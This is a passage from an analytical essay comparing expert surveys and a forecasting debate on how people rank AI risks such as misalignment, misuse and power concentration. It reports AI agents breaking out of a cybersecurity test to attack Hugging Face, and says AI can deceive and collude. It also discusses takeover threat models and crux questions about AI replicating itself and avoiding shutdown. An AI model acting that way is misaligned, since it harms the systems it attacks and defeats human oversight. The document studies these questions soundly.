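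The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, but one puts the chance of a catastrophe from all other AI causes at 2% and the other puts it at 18%. If they are asked to assume a catastrophe and say how likely it is that misuse caused it, the first will answer 50% and the second 10%, even though they agree about the risk of misuse. A wide spread of answers about war and misuse could therefore come entirely from disagreement about misaligned AI.

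In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they started working on AI safety or governance. This would fit the hypothesis if they had become more optimistic about alignment and moved that probability to war and misuse. But they may have moved it to the other two misaligned-AI scenarios, which had become prominent only in the previous few years. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents did not necessarily find the premises of "Superintelligence" less plausible, since they may have come to expect another scenario to happen first.

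*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes then-unpublished results from Clarke and colleagues, reports that people in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were slightly more worried about AI that optimizes for the wrong thing. The post's rough estimate of the gap, based on graphs, is 10% versus 15%. The groups may have differed because they held different views of alignment, but people may also find the dangers they study most vivid, or choose a field because of what they already fear.

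### The 2026 summit: where people want more effort

By 2026, human takeover had become a prominent concern in its own right, and a survey that February included it by name. It polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, and 59 respondents agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

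That question did not distinguish between causes, but another asked whether people trying to reduce existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or less of their resources to each kind of risk. The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources directed to it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, which is close to neutral. The average would have been about the same if eight people had answered "less" and everyone else had wanted no change.

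These answers don't rank the risks, because someone who fears misalignment most may think it already gets enough attention. One respondent said that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian takeover because the same agencies might cause it. That respondent's reasons are about which institutions to trust, not how hard alignment is.

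Respondents were also split on misaligned AI, which the average doesn't show. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. This difference over when AGI will arrive is the closest any of the three surveys comes to identifying a belief that divides people over misalignment.

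A defender of the single-crux hypothesis could reply, as with takeoff speed, that less time makes alignment harder. But someone who thinks AGI is decades away might want less effort on misalignment now because the work can wait, without being any more optimistic about it. The survey results fit both explanations. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of overall risk, but the correlation between expected arrival date and estimated risk was only −0.25, so arrival dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

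### Did the summit produce its own consensus?

One critic thought that the survey mostly amplified existing voices. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, which the critic estimated covers perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The reading list before the event prioritised memos by prominent people that promoted human takeover as a cause to work on. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the result as the views of leaders and key thinkers in the field.

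An organiser accepted that the event selected for people with certain views, and that some attendees had read the memos before answering. But the organisers picked out memos themselves only at first, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos that called for more emphasis on the risks from aligned AI did well, and some of the organisers' picks did less well. The organiser also thought that many people had answered before seeing the memos or the full agenda, and that many had considered the question long before.

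The votes do suggest that the interest in human takeover was genuine, but they came from the same selected group, so they don't show how widely others share it. Selection could also distort a test of the single-crux hypothesis, because a belief can explain differences between people only to the extent that they differ about it. If the summit left out people with extreme views about alignment, alignment would seem to explain less of the disagreement than it does in the field as a whole. A commenter named five groups that the summit might have missed, including MIRI's circle and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. The summit did at least include pessimists about the future, since nine respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more.

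The critic also found the words "on the current margin" confusing. Some people may have voted for more of everything, as though the total budget could grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. They could have been as worried about misaligned AI as ever and still given it a lower score because they wanted money for work on human takeover.

### The MIT Delphi study: the next five years

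The largest of the three surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a much wider range of experts and risks. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

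The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. This is a far lower bar than in the other two surveys. The five risks with the highest average severity, if nobody takes new measures against AI risks, were:

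| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top five are practically tied, and they cover most of the candidates for the greatest source of risk. Competitive dynamics is a structural risk, weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, and power centralization includes power concentration, although its definition also covers the unfair sharing of AI's benefits. Dangerous capabilities could fit almost any of these sources, because Saeri and colleagues define the category to include harm from malicious people, misaligned AI or plain failure. An expert worried about misaligned AI that can deceive people could have expressed that worry under this heading.

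The study also listed misaligned AI as a separate category. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, about the same as competitive dynamics and higher than false information. False information still ranks in the top five and misaligned AI does not, because the ranking is by average severity, which counts all levels of harm. A risk that is very likely to do substantial damage can score higher than one that will probably do little but might be disastrous.

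The five-year horizon also gives harms that are already under way an advantage in the ranking. Saeri and colleagues wanted a period short enough for experts to rely on visible trends, and thought that ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty. When they tested the questions, they found that some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year, so they raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. Cyberattacks need only get worse to reach that level, whereas an AI takeover requires systems that nobody had built in 2025. Only 22% of the respondents at the 2026 summit gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible but expects AGI in 2033 could reasonably give misaligned AI the same low score in this study as an optimist would.

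The experts who commented on misaligned AI disagreed about what could happen within five years. One expected that by 2030 AI would reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. This expert thought that would be enough for a misaligned system to mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure, and that a catastrophe was quite likely. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, and so expected many smaller harms rather than either safety or disaster.

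### One panel, several rankings

Each expert rated only the risks they knew well. About 125 of the 272 claimed expertise in misaligned AI, 80 in power centralization and 68 in competitive dynamics. The severity ranking therefore compares the opinions of different, overlapping groups, and need not match any one expert's ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subject.

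All the experts answered one question about all 24 risks, choosing up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most popular choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If people had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice the votes expected by chance. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the five most popular choices.

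The experts also repeated their severity ratings on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The chance of catastrophe fell for every risk, but by different amounts:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
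| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

Competitive dynamics is about level with power centralization without new measures, but well below it with them. The experts had the same general views about alignment when they answered both versions. Only their assumptions about what governments and companies would do differed, so those assumptions must have changed the order. This suggests that two people who agree about alignment could rank structural risk and power concentration differently because one expects institutions to act and the other does not.

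That inference needs care because Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different measures, and some may have included more research on alignment. The uncertainty in the estimates is also large compared with the differences between them. Without new measures, the 95% interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

The severity scale also makes it hard to rank the risks by how bad they are. A permanent worldwide dictatorship and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues accept that such a dictatorship may be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million deaths. The scores therefore reflect little of the fear that concentrated power could last forever.

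Unlike the 2020 survey, this one let people rate each risk separately, so a high score for misaligned AI did not force down the score for anything else. Saeri and colleagues found especially wide disagreement about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, and thought the lack of historical precedents made these risks hard to estimate. Their data are public, so an analyst could check whether experts who rated misaligned AI highly tended to give power centralization a low score, as the single-crux hypothesis suggests, or whether the same experts rated both highly. This test would still be indirect, because an expert's score for misaligned AI also depends on when they expect powerful systems and how much damage they think those systems could do.

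### Surveys that come close to a direct test

No later survey seems to have measured the same people's views on both alignment difficulty and the full range of risk sources, so none of these results tests the hypothesis directly.

An earlier questionnaire, whose recipients included MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, asked separately about existential risk from too little technical safety research and from misaligned AI. Someone who thought that even an enormous research effort might fail could give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. The gap between the two answers is therefore a rough measure of how hard that person thinks alignment is. But both questions concern misalignment, so the answers can't show how people rank it against misuse or power concentration.

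UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the opposite gap. It describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre found much less concern about existential threats than the public warnings of some computer scientists had suggested. But a researcher who names some other danger may think that alignment is easy, that powerful AI is far away, or that the idea of AI with its own goals is mistaken. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the last possibility by asking whether experts see AI as a tool or as an agent.

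## A survey that divided experts by whether AI is a tool or an agent

Field found that some experts think of AI as a tool, which does nothing until someone uses it, while others think of it as an agent, which pursues goals and might resist being stopped. This disagreement may be more basic than the one about alignment difficulty. People on opposite sides of it could rank the sources of risk differently without ever having considered how hard alignment is.

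### The nine statements

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Others were PhD students, LinkedIn contacts, or researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and supplied most of its AI safety researchers.

Field based the survey's nine statements on the most common objections in transcripts of 42 interviews, in which AI experts had responded to standard arguments for existential risk. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

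Field calls one cluster of beliefs "AI as controllable tool". People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The opposing cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", consists of the beliefs that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The remaining four statements were that AGI is too far away to worry about, that existing methods can produce it, that some AIs may have welfare that matters, and that safety work often wastes time.

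None of the nine survey items covers how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, or whether misuse is a greater danger than misalignment. The survey can therefore show which beliefs experts tend to hold together, but not how they rank the sources of risk.

### What divides the groups

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
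| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |

The column for safety researchers represents very few people. The percentages Field gives for each career are consistent with 86 answers in total, eight of them from safety researchers, and the averages in the column are consistent with seven respondents. If one of those seven had answered 5 instead of 1 about turning AIs off, the average would have been 1.86 instead of 1.29. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship, so they may not be typical of the profession.

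With that caution, safety researchers and academics disagree more about control and danger than about agency, which is not quite what the names of the clusters suggest. They differ by about half a point on whether AI will have its own goals, and by less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. The gap is more than one and a half points on both whether people can always turn AI off and whether the risks are overstated.

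The tool cluster combines several beliefs that bear on different parts of the model. An AI without goals of its own cannot be misaligned, which lowers *m*. A reliable off switch lowers *t*, the chance that a misaligned AI takes over. The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated is closer to a conclusion than a reason, and it applies to misuse as much as to misalignment.

The clusters are also groups of beliefs, not necessarily of people. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, although the two belong to opposite clusters. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, so one may account for as little as 6% of the variation in the other.

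Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight. Field also assigned respondents at random to read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and then asked them about the nine statements again. This could have shown whether a change in one belief led to a change in the others, but opinions barely moved.

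### From "AI is a tool" to "people are the danger"

If AI has no goals of its own, it cannot pursue goals that its developers did not intend, so misalignment is not one of the risks to rank. A person can reach this conclusion without any opinion about how hard alignment is. They can believe that nobody knows how to give a machine good goals and still not worry, because they don't expect machines to have goals.

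If AI is a tool, the danger must come from people, but not always from misuse. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is closer to power concentration. Another feared slow structural harms such as inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. A tool can also fail, and one respondent feared this would happen if a neural network drove a car. Someone who sees AI as a tool will therefore rank misuse first only if they fear malicious users more than powerful companies, bad incentives or accidents.

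Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reach a similar position after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that speculative and humanlike conceptions of AI were common, and that some papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. They want researchers to pay more attention to how AI is embedded in society, including the power of large technology companies. Their criticism of linking the danger to consciousness does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover argument, which requires only that an AI pursue goals effectively, whether or not it feels anything.

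### Two groups that worry about misuse

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a survey of AI researchers by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. In the summer of 2024, 3,718 researchers answered the survey's open question about their greatest worry. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 3.9% power concentration. These results seem at first to reflect the view that AI is a tool.

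Misuse was the most common answer, but most researchers named something else. Only about a quarter mentioned any problem with how people use AI, even counting overuse and uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues define "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation notes that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. Many who named misuse may not have been thinking of catastrophes.

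Some answers express the tool view. One researcher had no worries because AI is "just a software". Another did not fear a rogue superintelligence, but feared what people would do with much less intelligent systems. The clearest division, though, was over whether AGI is inevitable. About 5% of those who considered it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. People who doubt that AGI will arrive have little reason to fear misaligned AGI, however hard they think alignment would be.

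National security specialists also put misuse first, but they seem to view AI differently. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Disinformation came next at 51%, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

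The same respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or more. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is only a tool, or with much confidence that alignment will be easy.

They may have ranked misuse first because they expected a loss of control to do limited damage. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. In the model, someone with these views has a fairly high *m* and a low *t*, like the historian. The question may also have influenced their answers, since it was about threats to the United States and their work includes dealing with foreign adversaries.

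Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and warn that the respondents may be unusually interested in AI risk, which limits how far the results generalize. Like the other survey, theirs did not ask how hard alignment is. Still, the two surveys show that misuse can rank first both among people who rarely mention losing control of AI and among people who think losing control is quite likely.

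### Is "AI will be a tool" just another way of saying "alignment is easy"?

Someone defending the single-crux hypothesis can argue that the split over whether AI is a tool or an agent is a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Part of what makes alignment hard is keeping AI from seeking power. If capable AI will have no goals of its own, it will not seek power, and a large part of the problem does not arise. On this reading, someone who sees AI as a tool thinks alignment is easy.

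This is a good reply, but someone can think alignment is easy and still expect AI to pursue goals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is the best-known example. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, calls for AI that plans its actions to fulfil an objective and is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same year, that the objective can include guardrails, such as obeying humans unless doing so would hurt other people. He thinks a desire to dominate appears only in systems that have it built in, as social animals do. He expects engineers to improve the guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines, and expects their mistakes to be survivable, though he doesn't say the design will be simple.

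*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to an earlier paper by LeCun, accepts that AI of this kind might be controllable, but argues that this depends on solving a hard technical problem with the part of the design that determines the AI's ultimate goals. Both sides expect AI with goals and disagree about how hard those goals are to set, so this dispute is purely about how hard alignment is.

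LeCun's position also reveals an ambiguity in Field's survey. The statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals leaves unclear whether an objective given to an AI by its developers counts as its "own" goal, so someone who shares LeCun's view could reasonably agree or disagree.

The model can separate the two beliefs by splitting *m* into two factors. Let *g* be the chance that very capable AI will pursue goals at all, and *d* the chance that, if it does, those goals are not the intended ones. Then *m* = *g·d*.

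| | *g* | *d* | *m* | *m* if AI certainly has goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a tool | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |
| Expects goals that are easy to set | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |

These two people have the same *m*. If they also share the engineer's threshold of 9%, both rank a human takeover above an AI takeover. But if both become convinced that AI will certainly have goals, only the person who expected a tool reverses that ranking, so agency is a crux only for that person.

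The defender could accept all this and treat agency as one of the things that determine *m*, like takeoff speed. Agency should then affect the ranking of risks only through *m*, but it might also affect it through misuse. An AI with LeCun's guardrails would refuse to help a user hurt other people, while a pure tool could be used by anyone for any purpose. The difference is one of degree, since developers can put filters on a tool too. But it gives someone with the tool view a reason to rank misuse higher than LeCun would, even if they agree on how unlikely an AI takeover is.

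### What the agents of 2026 change

The surveys of AI researchers took place before AI agents could work alone for long periods. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would gradually change from an assistant or tool into an autonomous developer of AI. For people who expect this, AI could be a tool in one year and an agent in a later one.

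In July 2026, six days after Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It was one of several incidents that summer in which AI broke through its limits and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude from these incidents that AI can carry out an entire hack on its own, deceive people and secretly collude on difficult tasks. They contrast an actual adversary with a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score.

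A supporter of the tool view could say that the agents were still pursuing a task people had given them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask how investigators can distinguish an AI's real tendencies from the effects of badly written test instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says there is no established method for deciding what goals an agent has, and argues that researchers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The incident therefore does not prove that the agents had goals of their own.

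No malicious user directed the attack, so it does undermine the inference from "AI has no goals of its own" to "only its users can be dangerous". An AI carrying out a task someone else gave it can still do harm that nobody asked for, so misalignment belongs in the ranking of risks.

It need not make misalignment the top-ranked risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also ask what will happen when a real adversary directs agents with these abilities. Someone who had doubted that AI could carry out such an attack might raise their estimates of both misalignment and misuse without changing which they rank higher.

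## Sceptical forecasters and concerned experts in a structured debate

None of these surveys could show whether people who change their minds about alignment also change their ranking of the risks, but a debate could. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 between people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

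### Two camps of eleven

The sceptical camp had nine superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and two domain experts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned camp had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

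The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so the headline forecasts leave out most takeovers by humans.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each summarized the other's view and both looked for cruxes.

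The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after the discussions made an AI takeover that leaves people alive seem more likely. One sceptic raised their forecast after discussing whether AI would seek power whatever its goals, which is close to changing one's mind about alignment. They later lowered it because regulation seemed likely to slow AI down. Too few people changed their views of alignment for the debate to show how such a change affects which AI risks people rank highest.

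Small changes in belief are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. Of those who said whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

The organizers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one about events by 2030. For each crux *C*, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe, *U*, if it did. The chance of catastrophe if it did not happen then follows from

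P(*U*) = P(*C*)·P(*U* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*))·P(*U* | not *C*).

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated two scores from these numbers. The "value of information" is how much one person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. The "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, and it is negative if the gap should widen. Both scores depend on how likely each answer is, so an event that would change forecasts a lot usually still scores low if almost nobody expects it.

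The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI for dangerous abilities. The forecasts of two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the scoring works. Blake, a sceptic, gave such a finding a 15% chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a shared estimate of 22.2%.

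Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For two forecasts *p* and *q*, their measure works out as

*D* = (*p* − *q*) · log₁₀ [ (*p*/(1−*p*)) / (*q*/(1−*q*)) ].

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
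| Models have the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| No such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

*D* should fall by 5.35%, and the plain gap by about one percentage point (the report's figure of 1.2 points appears to be 5.35% of 22.7). If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. They converge on average only because evaluators are more likely not to find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried.

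This question narrowed the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. It is also ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether avoiding shutdown means renting space from several cloud providers and restarting deleted copies, or the much harder task of breaking into secured computing clusters. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't settle the question by itself, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models can do all three things.

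The best crux closes only about 5% of the gap, partly because the sceptics started so low. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The participants also considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how much of the gap several cruxes combined would close.

### Alignment was a crux for one camp

The table gives median forecasts for six of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.10%.

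| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | Widens by 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | Widens by 10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% | Narrows by 5% |
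| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | Narrows by 1% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 0.10% | Widens by 7% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | Widens by 5% |

Solving alignment would remove nearly all of the median concerned participant's worry but none of the median sceptic's. Alignment difficulty is therefore a crux for the concerned participants but apparently not for the sceptics.

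Both camps also put the chance of an agreed solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%, while their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. The shared 5% is weak evidence that they agreed on how hard alignment is, because the question was about a theoretical solution that would satisfy experts chosen by the concerned camp. Several sceptics expected testing and good but imperfect guardrails to be enough, so in effect they thought alignment was easier in practice. If they already expected alignment to go well, news of a solution would change their forecasts little.

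The sceptics' most informative cruxes were about other questions. The top one was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and the next was whether a panel of top forecasters would be at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. Sceptics often argued that killing everyone is very difficult. In the model, this lowers *t*, the chance that misaligned AI succeeds, but not *m*. Two more of their top five cruxes were about AI agency: whether AI would sway an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer would try to disable an expensive system after it sought power.

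The questions about speed and regulation were less helpful than one might expect. Participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be bad news. Ten would become more worried, four would not change their forecasts, and eight would become less worried because growth would suggest that people can control powerful AI. A US law requiring tests before deployment would not have changed the median forecast in either camp.

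All these scores depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts that spring because of policy news. On another question, about two escalating AI disasters, the concerned participants' median conditional forecast was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

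### More agreement over a thousand years

The camps were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
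| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the agreement comes from including milder outcomes rather than from extending the time horizon. With those outcomes included, the concerned camp's median is less than five times the sceptics' even for the period before 2100, compared with 250 times for existential catastrophe at the start. The sceptics still took their low estimates seriously, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk."

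The concerned camp put the probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics pointed to tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that society would choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

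### Why they disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found little evidence that the camps had misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's best arguments. Different expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the gap. Different expectations about the longer term explained more. The camps disagreed about when AI will far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. Only the disagreement about AI's goals concerns how hard alignment is.

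Their remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarizes an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient.

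A difference in worldview could shape both people's beliefs about alignment and their fear of AI takeover, as a pessimistic temperament could. For each camp, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people who reason as that camp does would change their minds. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not shift the median sceptic's view.

### Whose forecasts of AI progress did better?

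Most of the crux questions run until 2030, but some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts can already be checked. Rosenberg and colleagues report that its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up from September 2025, which found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

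This is a reason to doubt the sceptics' judgement of how fast AI improves, since all of them came from that tournament and most were superforecasters. It needn't change their view of the danger, because the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030.

### From total risk to rankings

The debate was about how large the total risk from AI is, so its crux scores can't explain why people rank the sources differently. A supplementary survey of the same participants did ask about separate outcomes by 2100:

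| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group rated intentional action by AI as a much more likely cause of extinction than misuse, while the sceptics ranked misuse first by a narrow margin. We would expect this reversal if the disagreement came down to how hard alignment is, but also if the groups disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. The sceptics' ranking also depends on differences of about 0.01 percentage points in estimates from eleven people.

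Although the two camps differed greatly in their fear of misaligned AI, both ranked deliberate human harm above it as a cause of very low well-being, by similar ratios. The survey's example of such harm was a global surveillance state, which is close to power concentration. These rankings come from group medians, though, and may not match any one participant's.

Researchers could apply the same method to rankings by asking each person for the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, misuse, power concentration and structural risk, first unconditionally and then supposing that a crux happens. The definition of catastrophe would need to include permanent dictatorship. The formula for P(*U*) applies to each source separately, and dividing each result by the total gives that source's share of the risk. A good crux would bring two people's shares closer together.

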